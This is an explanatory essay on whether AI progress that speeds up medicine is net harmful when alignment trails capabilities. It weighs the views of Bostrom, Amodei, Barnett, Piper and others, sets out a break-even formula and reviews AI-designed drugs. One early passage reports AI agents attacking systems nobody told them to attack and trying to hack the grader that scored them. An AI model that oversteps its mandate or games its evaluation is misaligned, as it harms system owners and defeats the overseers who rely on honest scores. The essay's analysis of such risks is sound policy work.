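# Is AI progress that cures disease net harmful if alignment lags behind capabilities?

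## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

The claim that AI progress can do more harm than good even when it cures disease is part of a wider debate about how fast to build powerful AI. People who make the claim usually accept that AI helps medicine. They worry that the same progress speeds up the arrival of AI systems that could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity, and that researchers do not yet know how to make such systems safe. Their opponents reply that disease and old age already kill nearly everyone, and that faster AI progress might prevent these deaths.

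In an invented case, a company improves its AI model, and a team of biologists uses it to find a cancer drug two years sooner than they otherwise would have. The drug saves 50,000 people a year, so the improvement saves about 100,000 lives. The company's engineers also use the model to write code and run experiments for the next model, so superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, arrives three weeks earlier. Does the improvement leave the world better off?

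The 100,000 lives clearly count in the drug's favour, but the three weeks could count either way. Safety researchers would have three weeks less to work before the most dangerous systems exist. But if superintelligence turns out well and ends most disease, its benefits would also start three weeks sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from disease, ageing and other misfortunes at 170,000 a day, or about 3.6 million in three weeks. The side effect could therefore do more good or more harm than the drug does good, depending mostly on how much those weeks change the chance of a catastrophe.

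### The vocabulary of the dispute

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, regardless of what anyone uses it for, such as designing a molecule or breaking into a hospital's network. Alignment means making a system reliably pursue the goals its developers and users intend. A very capable system can be badly aligned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) describes an example from OpenAI, a rival of his company, Anthropic. A swarm of AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the grader scoring their performance.

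The alignment lag is the time between the arrival of dangerous capabilities and that of alignment methods adequate for them. If adequate methods come first, there is no lag, and the case against medical AI progress is much weaker.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an irreversible loss of humanity's control over its future. Even a very large disaster does not count if humanity would recover from it. For example, Amodei fears that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but humanity would recover from that. The catastrophe probability, often written p(doom), is the chance that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe.

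Published figures for this probability need care because they refer to different outcomes. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press report on WPXI, cites Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the picture of AI developers rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology.

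The argument that medical AI is net harmful depends on people being able to use extra time to lower the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the probability of catastrophe were 10% whenever superintelligence arrived, whether this decade or next century. If superintelligence then arrived three weeks early, the probability would still be 10%, and the outcome, good or bad, would come three weeks sooner.

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI capability will arrive. Writers on AI risk also say that an advance "shortens timelines" when it makes the capability itself arrive sooner, as the improved model does in the cancer case.

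The term hazard rate comes from actuaries and means the chance per unit of time that a death or a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. If the hazard stays constant at *m* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*mt*), and the average remaining lifespan is 1/*m* years. Bostrom gives the yearly hazard for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries as roughly 0.05 to 0.08%. At a constant 0.07%, a person would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Nobody comes near this, because the hazard climbs steeply with age. Ending ageing would mean stopping that climb. The same arithmetic applies to catastrophes, so a 1% chance each year adds up to about 9.6% over ten years.

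State risk builds up with time spent in a condition, while step risk comes all at once on moving to a new one. Much of the disagreement depends on which kind of risk people have in mind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by WPXI, compares the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is unharmed. Bostrom thinks this comparison is misleading and prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have bypass surgery. The operation might kill the patient, which is a step risk, but each day without it adds a small chance of a fatal heart attack, which is a state risk. Whether the patient should have surgery now or wait for a better surgeon depends on numbers that the analogy doesn't include.

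### Three kinds of medical AI progress

Someone who praises AI for curing disease may have any of three quite different things in mind.

Specialised medical AI means a system built for one family of biomedical tasks. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists use the shapes to work out what a protein does and where a drug might attach to it. AlphaFold cannot write software or plan a cyberattack, and it does not design its own successor. If it brings superintelligence closer at all, it does so indirectly, for instance by drawing money and talented people into AI. The argument for net harm is weakest for systems like this, and anyone making it needs to explain how they would bring superintelligence closer.

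General-purpose AI is a model that can do many kinds of work, including medical research. One such model can summarise the literature on a tumour, write the code to analyse a trial and then help an engineer train a better model. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, had this sort of system in mind in a blog post of 30 November 2026. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the post credits AI with already "helping us find treatments for diseases" and also calls for limits on superintelligence. The medical help and the danger come from the same line of products. The cancer case above also involves general-purpose AI. The argument applies directly to general-purpose models, though how strongly depends on how much of an improvement goes into biology and how much into building more AI.

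A further hope is that superintelligence will end ageing. Bostrom imagines cures for all diseases and therapies that restore old people to youthful vigour, with Alzheimer's patients regrowing lost neurons. No such treatments exist. The objection that medical progress speeds up dangerous AI as a side effect makes little sense here, because the dangerous AI would itself be the source of the cures, and nobody could have them without the risk. The potential benefits are also far larger than any single drug could offer, so the argument for net harm has the most benefit to outweigh in the case where the link to danger is beyond dispute.

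Both camps confuse narrow AI tools with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A defender of rapid progress who cites AlphaFold as proof of what faster frontier AI will do for patients is relying on the record of a narrow tool that nobody proposes to slow down. A critic who condemns protein prediction because superintelligence may be lethal makes the same mistake.

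### Two meanings of "net negative"

"AI progress is net negative" can mean two things. The total claim is that all AI progress taken together does harm, meaning the world would be better if it stopped or had never begun. The marginal claim is that one further advance does harm, compared with a world that lacks that advance but in which everything else, including the work of rival companies, carries on.

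The marginal claim must count only what the advance changes. In the cancer case, the biologists would have found the drug two years later anyway, so the benefit is the lives saved in those two years rather than everyone the drug will ever save. The harm is likewise limited to moving the date of superintelligence by three weeks, since the company did not create the danger by itself. Competition reduces both the benefit and the harm further, because a rival may soon make the same improvement. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that holds back on its own may therefore do little to delay either superintelligence or the drug.

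A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Amodei rejects the total claim. He expects great benefits from AI, and in his November essay he calls stopping or pausing its development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he also wants frontier capabilities to advance more slowly than they do now, which comes close to saying that some further advances, at the present pace, do more harm than good. Conversely, someone convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone could still welcome a narrow tool for designing antibiotics, as long as it did not hasten superintelligence.

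Evidence for one claim may therefore have little bearing on the other. Bostrom's 2026 paper models both kinds of question. One model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, and the other considers when to launch. Even if launching today is better than never launching, launching in five years might be better still. Most decisions that companies and governments face are about pace or the next model, so they fall under the marginal claim. But the total claim is also relevant to current politics. WPXI reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a law to ban superintelligence permanently.

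### How the dispute developed

Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", on what is lost when technology is delayed, argued that even very long delays can be worth accepting if they lower existential risk, provided that one counts the future lives at stake. Amodei's 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, brought the medical promise of AI to a wide readership. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, describes the essay's central vision as a century's worth of scientific progress squeezed into a decade.

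Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the opposite case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Bostrom, they think superintelligence would almost certainly bring doom, and they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. He adds that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

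Bostrom answered them in a 2026 working paper. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and under many of his assumptions he recommends moving quickly to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most mental work), then pausing briefly before full deployment. This shocked readers who knew Bostrom as a leading voice on existential risk. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who counts himself among those readers, called the position abhorrent and objected that Bostrom had left out both future generations and the consent of the people whose lives were at stake. He classed both Bostrom and Amodei as accelerationists.

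By September Amodei no longer fitted there so easily. *We Must Pace the Frontier* opens with his belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He then argues that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had gone badly wrong. Altman agreed the day the essay appeared, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was "right", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Later that month the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety auditors.

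On 30 November, Amodei's second essay proposed federal legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human guidance. Anthropic had also delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company will wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it in research to make future models more capable. OpenAI's post followed within hours. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say what the first limit should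 be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Some critics consider these measures much too small. A day later, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but argued that very low risk would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. Much of the argument is now about how long a delay should last, since Anthropic's actual postponement is measured in weeks and Lifland thinks years are needed.

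Governments had settled little about AI by early December. WPXI reports that Congress had several bills and drafts on safety standards, independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting, but no consensus on which ideas could pass. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". Democrats, who take control of Congress in 2027, intend to legislate, but Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

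## The argument and its break-even point

People who make the argument seldom write it out in steps. Applied to a single advance, such as the improved model that led to the invented cancer drug, it has four premises:

1. The advance speeds up general AI capabilities, so superintelligence arrives earlier.
2. Because superintelligence arrives earlier, researchers have done less alignment work by the time it exists.
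3. Less alignment work means a higher catastrophe probability.
4. The expected loss from that higher probability is larger than the medical gain.

If all four are true, the advance does more harm than good, even though the drug works. An expected loss is a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive is an expected loss of 8.3 million lives.

### Where the argument can break

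If the advance does not speed up general capabilities, there is no harm to weigh against the drug. This is the usual defence of AlphaFold and similar tools. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) favours faster development, largely for the medical and economic benefits to people alive today, but he does not rely on this defence. He disagreed with a commenter who suggested speeding up tools like AlphaFold while slowing down large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. He expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can replace workers in many kinds of jobs, because new medicine also depends on manufacturing, distribution and whole supporting industries. He points out that more medical research in 1925 would not have made MRI machines widespread, since they needed large helium liquefaction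 plants. He also thinks the same properties make such agents useful and risky, so he largely accepts that the most valuable medical AI is also the most dangerous AI. To argue for speed, he therefore has to reject one of the later premises.

Earlier arrival of AGI might not mean less alignment work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once systems capable of AGI exist, because researchers could then test the real system in confinement and use it to help with safety work. A month of research at that stage might achieve more than a month today. If a company reached that stage three weeks early and then waited three extra weeks before deploying the system, it could even be better prepared than it would have been without the advance. But this depends on the company waiting, which is doubtful when a rival is close behind.

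Barnett goes further and says that technologies become safer mainly through widespread use. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia improved because people saw what went wrong under real conditions and fixed it in later versions. On this view, a delay interrupts the process that makes AI safe. The commenter titotal agreed that people adapt to a technology as it spreads, but replied that adapting is harder when change is very quick. Engineers can study a plane crash and improve later designs, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Barnett's examples are therefore much better evidence that people can learn from today's AI systems than that they could learn from a superintelligence that might take over.

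More alignment work might also fail to lower the probability of catastrophe, either because the work achieves nothing or because waiting creates new dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks, and tends to raise it otherwise. During the delay, war or a hardware overhang (a stock of unused computing power that would let capabilities jump once development resumed) could make AI riskier. Suppose a year of delay removed 0.8 percentage points of AI risk but exposed humanity to 0.3 points of risk from other sources that a successful superintelligence would have ended. Total risk would then fall by only 0.5 points.

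Someone who accepts all of this can still deny that the expected loss exceeds the medical gain. A simple inequality shows which numbers determine whether it does.

### The inequality, in lives of people now alive

The net gain from an advance, counted in lives, is

*Net gain = L + d·D·f − d·k·N*

- *L* is the number of lives the advance saves directly, for example through a new drug.
- *d* is the number of years by which it brings superintelligence forward.
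- *D* is the number of people who die each year.
- *f* is the share of those deaths that superintelligence would prevent, allowing for the chance that it fails.
- *k* is the catastrophe probability added per year of acceleration.
- *N* is the number of people alive.

The advance is worth having by this count if the result is above zero. The middle term, *d·D·f*, is easy to overlook and represents the people who would have died just before superintelligence arrived but live because it came sooner.

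These figures are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives *D* = 62 million a year. Let *N* be 8.3 billion and *f* be 0.8, and suppose that an advance saves a million lives directly (*L* = 1 million) and brings superintelligence forward by one week. About 1.19 million people die in a week, and 80% of that is 0.95 million. Adding the million lives saved directly gives a total gain of 1.95 million.

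If *k* is 1 percentage point per year, one week adds about 0.019 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, or roughly 1 chance in 5,200. Across 8.3 billion people, that is 1.6 million expected deaths, and the advance still saves about 0.4 million lives on balance. If *k* is 3 points, the expected deaths rise to 4.8 million and the advance causes a net loss of about 2.8 million lives.

Setting the net gain to zero and solving for *k* gives the break-even risk:

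*k = (L/d + D·f) / N*

In the example, *L/d* is 52 million lives per year of acceleration and *D·f* is 50 million. The break-even is their sum divided by 8.3 billion, or about 1.2 percentage points per year. Without any direct medical benefit, it is about 0.6 points. The table applies the same formula to other advances, with *D*, *f* and *N* unchanged.

| Advance | Lives saved directly | Superintelligence arrives earlier by | Break-even *k*, in points per year |
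|---|---|---|---|
| No direct medical benefit | 0 | any small amount | 0.60 |
| The invented cancer drug | 100,000 | three weeks | 0.62 |
| The worked example | 1 million | one week | 1.2 |
| A specialised tool with a slight side effect | 1 million | one day | 5.0 |

The cancer drug barely changes the threshold. It saves 100,000 people, whereas getting superintelligence three weeks earlier would save about 2.9 million if things went well and could kill many more in expectation if *k* were high. For a general-purpose model, then, the argument is almost entirely about whether superintelligence should come sooner. The specialised tool, by contrast, does a great deal of direct good for each day of acceleration, so it would do net harm only if *k* exceeded 5 points a year.

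*k* differs from the probability of catastrophe. Someone who thinks catastrophe very likely can still have a low *k* if they believe an extra year would change little, perhaps because companies would waste it. Someone who puts the total risk at 5% and expects a year of good research to remove a fifth of it has a *k* of 1 percentage point. The formula works better for small shifts in timing than for large ones, since a tenth year of delay may reduce risk by much less than the first.

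The break-even also depends on *f*. If superintelligence would prevent only 40% of deaths, the break-even without direct benefits falls from 0.6 to 0.3 points. Slow clinical trials have less effect than one might expect, because even if cures took ten years to reach patients after superintelligence arrived, they would still reach them a week sooner if it arrived a week sooner.

Ordinary medical progress also lowers the threshold, by reducing *D*. If better treatments halved annual deaths, half as many people would die during a delay, and the break-even point without direct benefits would again be 0.3 points. Bostrom told readers of his paper that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the timelines that are best for existing people. Medical AI that does not speed up general capabilities would therefore make it easier to justify slowing down the AI that does.

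### Barnett's two cases

Barnett would accept a one-year delay to AI if it cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but he would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Both judgments agree with the inequality. The table below treats both cases as delays, so each year of waiting loses *D·f* lives, or about 50 million, and each percentage point of risk removed saves 83 million in expectation. The two middle rows are added for comparison and are not Barnett's.

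| Delay | Total cut in risk | Cut per year | Deaths the delay allows | Expected deaths it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Barnett accepts) | 10 points | 10 points | 50 million | 830 million |
| 1 year | 1 point | 1 point | 50 million | 83 million |
| 2 years | 1 point | 0.5 points | 100 million | 83 million |
| 10 years (Barnett rejects) | 1 point | 0.1 points | 500 million | 83 million |

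Barnett estimates that a ten-year delay would lead to "nearly a billion" deaths. That looks too high, since at 62 million deaths a year, AI could prevent at most 620 million in a decade. Even with the lower figure, the delay would lead to several times as many deaths as it prevented.

His two cases differ a hundredfold in how much safety each year of delay adds, and the break-even point lies between them. Many people who want to slow AI down could agree with him about both. The hard cases are in the middle, where a one-point reduction in risk justifies a delay of about 20 months at most. Barnett favours acceleration because he thinks the real figure is near the bottom of the range. He considers extinction caused by AI very unlikely and doubts that delay would meaningfully reduce the chance of it, partly because language models have become better at doing what users want and staying within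 their safety guidelines. He wrote that in January, before the attack by OpenAI's agents that alarmed Amodei, and the attack is at least awkward for this part of his case. Estimates of how much safety a delay adds differ widely, and the inequality can't be used to decide between them.

In another post, *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett offers a rougher guide. He thinks that for people concerned with their own prospects, acceleration makes sense if they put the extinction risk at, say, below 15%, and delay if they put it above 50%. But these are levels of total risk, and the value of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a year of research to lower it by one percentage point should want that year, because the break-even is only about 0.7 points even with *f* at 0.9. Someone who puts the risk at 60% and expects the year to lower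 it by 0.1 points should not, at least when counting lives. Superintelligence could then prevent at most 40% of deaths, which lowers the break-even to 0.3 points, but that is still more than the 0.1 points gained by waiting.

### How advocates of slowing state the argument

In his post, Barnett also reconstructs what he calls the standard case for delay, based on years of discussions with effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. On this view, even a tiny reduction in existential risk outweighs any gain from faster technology because so many future lives are at stake, and delay gives researchers and regulators time to reduce the risk from AI. In this version of the argument, the deaths of people who miss out on medical breakthroughs are negligible by comparison. Barnett acknowledges that advocates of delay have other arguments.

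One of those advocates, Kelsey Piper, treats the medical harm of delay as substantial. She wrote *The costs of caution* (2023) for Planned Obsolescence, her blog with Ajeya Cotra, in reply to a man on Twitter who had objected to calls for a moratorium on AI. He asked what it would mean for people with a terminal illness who believe AI could speed up medicine and who do not have time to wait. Piper thought his objection deserved a full hearing.

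Piper puts the death toll of delaying AI as high as an accelerationist would. About 150,000 people die every day, and she considers nearly all of these deaths preventable with sufficiently advanced medical technology. Five million families a year lose a child under five. She writes that if AI could do everything today's tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers do, the world could have hundreds of millions of researchers, all considerably better than the best humans. Someone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then see a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving. Piper's own grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought that hastening advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years.

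She still wanted to slow down, because the risk of a catastrophe with no recovery seemed too high to her. She explains in a footnote that this judgement assumes little progress on building such systems safely, and that most of her hope lies in people slowing down and working out how to do so. In terms of the inequality, she grants that *D·f* is very large but argues that *k* is larger. She gives no figure for *k*, but a minimum follows from her other numbers. If 150,000 people die each day and all of those deaths are preventable, a year of delay would have to cut the probability of catastrophe by about 0.66 percentage points to save more living people than would die because of it.

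Piper also criticises people on her own side who ask why anyone would risk the world for trivial toys. She thinks that hopes and fears about AI rest on the same belief, that people may be able to build minds that can do everything humans can and much more. Barnett, on the other side of the debate, says that an AI that could kill everyone with advanced nanotechnology could also use technology that powerful to cure ageing. Neither side can consistently assume that AI will be powerful enough for its own argument but too weak for the other's.

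Yudkowsky and Soares accept the medical promise but think that a rushed superintelligence would not deliver it. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the objection that people will die during a delay by saying that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". They also deny that the choice is between having AI's benefits now and never having them, since people could take the time to build it properly. Their pessimism makes *f* very small. If superintelligence had only a 5% chance of going well, the break-even would be at most 0.04 points a year, and almost any useful safety research would justify waiting. A reader who thinks it has a 90% chance of going well will find this reply unconvincing, because on that view most of the patients who die during the delay would have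 lived without it.

### Counting years of life, or people not yet born

So far, the deaths of a five-year-old and a 90-year-old have counted the same. Many people would prefer to count the years each person loses. The break-even is then the figure without direct benefits (0.6 points) multiplied by the years gained per person saved and divided by the years lost per person killed.

Suppose AI improves medicine but does not stop ageing. Most people who die in a given year are old, so a cure might give each of them ten more years, while a catastrophe would take about 40 years from the average person alive today. The break-even then falls to 0.15 points a year. Now suppose superintelligence ends ageing and each person saved gains another 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's calculation. If each victim of a catastrophe still loses only 40 years, the break-even rises to about 21 points a year.

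But that second calculation makes sense only if the alternative is never to build superintelligence. If the alternative is to build it a little later, a person killed by the rushed version also loses the 1,400 years that a safer version would have provided. The long lifespans then cancel, and the break-even point returns to about 0.6 points. The prospect of very long lives therefore supports building superintelligence at all much more strongly than it supports building it sooner. Bostrom's life-expectancy models cover both questions in more detail.

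Counting years also makes delay valuable even if it doesn't improve safety, because postponing a catastrophe that is coming anyway gives everyone some extra time. *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day*, a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this idea to value one day's delay at about $0.5 billion. It assumes a 10% chance of extinction and 10 billion people, which makes the delay worth a billion days of life, and a price of roughly $0.50 per day of life, taken from the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimates.

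But superintelligence would have saved some of the people who die during the extra day. At 170,000 deaths a day and a 90% chance of success, that is up to 153,000 people. If each would have gained more than about 18 years, they lose more than the billion days everyone else gains. A delay that doesn't improve safety is therefore worthwhile only if the medical benefits of superintelligence are fairly modest.

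Counting future people lowers the threshold, whereas very long lives raise it. Extinction would prevent future people from existing, but a short delay in curing diseases would not affect most of them. Giving their lives full weight means adding them to *N*. If the people who could still be born number ten times the present population, the break-even without direct benefits drops from 0.6 to about 0.05 points a year. With the 10²³ future lives that Barnett takes from Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", it drops to about 5 chances in 10¹⁶, and practically any reduction in risk would justify a year's delay.

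Barnett's main objection is that an AI that destroyed humanity would probably build its own civilisation. If that civilisation were worth as much as a human one, the future lives would cancel out and the threshold would go back to 0.6 points.

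## How much AI adds to medicine, and how soon

The inequality relies on assumptions about two medical quantities: *L*, the lives that an advance saves directly, and *f*, the share of deaths that superintelligence would prevent. Both depend on why medical progress is slow. Better AI could help a great deal if researchers mostly lack good ideas, but it will help much less if they mostly have to wait for mice to grow tumours and patients to recover.

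### One drug from target to patient

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs and is often fatal. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports the company's claim that rentosertib is the first drug discovered and designed with generative AI to reach a phase 3 trial.

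Work on a new drug usually begins with a target, a protein that helps to drive the disease. Insilico Medicine used its software to rank possible targets and chose TNIK. Nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, according to Zuojun Xu, who leads the current trial (Insilico Medicine, 2026). AI makes this search faster, but it cannot show whether blocking the protein will help a patient. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that other targets for the same disease had looked promising and then failed in clinical trials.

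Chemists then need a molecule that blocks the target without doing too much else. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how Insilico's software generated molecules that would bond to one part of TNIK and fill a deep pocket next to it. The company took about 18 months to get from target discovery to a candidate ready for formal preclinical testing. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives the industry norm as three to five years. Insilico Medicine's own *AI Meets IPF* puts the norm at 2.5 to 4 years and the company's average at 13 months from the start of a project. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about the 18 months and about a reported cost of $150,000, because both figures come from the industry. A saving of a year or two still looks plausible.

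Before giving a drug to people, researchers test it in cells and animals. AI can spare them some of this work. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, told the Center for Humane Technology that programs trained on compounds with known side effects are predicting well which new compounds will be toxic. A company can then drop those compounds early, but it still has to test the rest in animals for weeks or months.

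Human trials come in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety, usually in healthy people, and Insilico's main phase 1 trial had 78 volunteers. Phase 2 looks for the first signs that the drug works. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of rentosertib's phase 2a trial, a small, early phase 2 trial. Doctors at 22 sites in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three doses of rentosertib for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines, and neither the doctors nor the patients knew who was taking what. The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group, according to BiopharmaTrend's *AI-designed TNIK inhibitor shows lung function gains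 in IPF* (2025).

That is a gap of about 119 mL, and the smallest change that matters to patients is roughly 80 mL. But the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Each of the four groups had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have shifted a group's average a lot, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years. The safety results were reassuring. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports similar rates of adverse events in every group, including placebo, with rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

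Phase 3 tests whether the benefit persists in more patients and over a longer time. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a 52-week, placebo-controlled trial of 320 patients at 47 centres in China. Its main measure is how fast patients lose lung capacity. The first patient took a dose on 9 September 2026. Xu expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 "under favorable conditions", so patients in China could have the drug in the second half of 2029 at the earliest.

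Insilico got its encouraging phase 2a result for rentosertib in 2024. Even if everything goes well, approval will come five or six years after that first evidence that the drug works, whereas finding the target and designing the molecule took 18 months. AI can help a company recruit patients and analyse the results sooner, but a trial that treats each patient for 52 weeks will still take at least that long.

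After phase 3, regulators review the evidence, factories make the drug in quantity, and health systems have to pay for it and get it to patients. AI can help draft an application or plan a production line, but it does little for a patient who lives far from a clinic or cannot afford the drug. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei is fairly relaxed about this stage because new medicines generally reach patients, unlike many other inventions that work technically. He makes an exception for infectious disease, since poverty and inequality also affect whether an infection can be wiped out everywhere. Kelsey Piper puts the number of young children who die each year at five million. Many of them die of illnesses that doctors can already treat, such as pneumonia and malaria, so a faster search for new molecules would do little for them.

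### Late-stage results and success rates

Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib has completed phase 3, which puts it further ahead than rentosertib. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes zasocitinib as designed with AI. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two trials, 61.3% and 51.9% of patients on zasocitinib had at least a 90% improvement in their skin after 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on placebo and about 16% on apremilast, an older pill. In a later trial against Sotyktu, a rival from Bristol Myers Squibb, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times Sotyktu's rate.

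Takeda announced in September that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had accepted its application for priority review. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected decision date, about 15 months after Takeda first reported that the trials had succeeded.

Zasocitinib is strong evidence that a molecule designed with AI can succeed in large trials, but weaker evidence that AI finds cures nobody else would have found. Sotyktu blocks the same protein, TYK2, so AI's contribution was a better molecule for a known target. Zasocitinib treats psoriasis, which rarely kills anyone and already has several other treatments. It could make life much better for many people and still add almost nothing to *L*, which counts only deaths.

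Other claims that AI discovered a medicine are weaker. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* discusses a Moderna cancer vaccine that AI enthusiasts celebrated in August 2026. Moderna's researchers had used machine learning, as most large biomedical projects now do. But the vaccine entered phase 1 in September 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and the preclinical work began years earlier. No drug labelled as an AI discovery had reached the market by August 2026.

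The best available figures on success rates come from Goldman Sachs, as summarised in Faster, Please!'s *Must AI cure cancer?*. The bank's analysts looked at roughly 100 drug candidates developed with AI and put their overall success rate at about 10%, compared with about 6% historically, with the largest gains in phase 1 and 2 trials. At those rates, a company would need about 10 candidates for each approved drug, down from about 17.

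If no drug labelled as an AI discovery had reached the market, though, the 10% must rest partly on an assumption about how AI-developed drugs will do in phase 3, which very few have completed. AI may be good at designing molecules that are safe and hit their targets, which would help most in the early phases, but no better than people at choosing targets that matter for the disease. If so, more of its candidates would fail late, after companies had spent the most on them.

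### What AlphaFold has changed

AlphaFold is the usual example of what AI can do for biology. In July 2021, DeepMind released predicted shapes for the proteins of the human body. Structural biologists had needed about 50 years to work out half of them, according to Transformer, and a PhD student could spend most of their twenties working out a handful. The Nobel committee honoured the work in 2024.

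Drug designers can often start from a predicted protein shape and skip a long laboratory project. This shortens discovery, an early stage, but not the trials. If it saved a year, a 12-year development would take 11. Designers also cannot tell from a protein's shape whether blocking the protein will help patients.

Protein structure was also unusually well suited to AI. DeepMind had the Protein Data Bank, a huge collection of clean, standardised structures that biologists had assembled over decades. The goal was clearly defined, and laboratories could check the predictions. Cancer researchers have nothing comparable. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and even a single type is complicated. Breast cancer, for example, sends chemical signals to distant organs before it spreads, and someone could know the shape of every protein involved without knowing why those signals lead to new tumours. Amodei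 himself calls AlphaFold a proof of principle from "a narrow tool in a narrow domain".

### How far faster discovery can go

Suppose discovery takes 5 years for a typical drug, and trials and approval take 7. Making discovery ten times faster would cut the total only from 12 years to 7.5. The table shows this and some other changes.

| Change | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
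| None | 5 years | 7 years | 12 years |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Trials and approval twice as fast | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Discovery ten times faster, trials and approval twice as fast | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Discovery ten times faster, trials and approval in one year | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Once discovery is ten times faster, even perfect AI can cut only another six months from it. Any further gains have to come from trials and approval. Goldman's analysts expect AI to shorten development by 20 to 25%, or about three years. Half of that would come from faster discovery, and much of the rest from quicker recruitment and data analysis. That would cut the 12-year example to about nine years.

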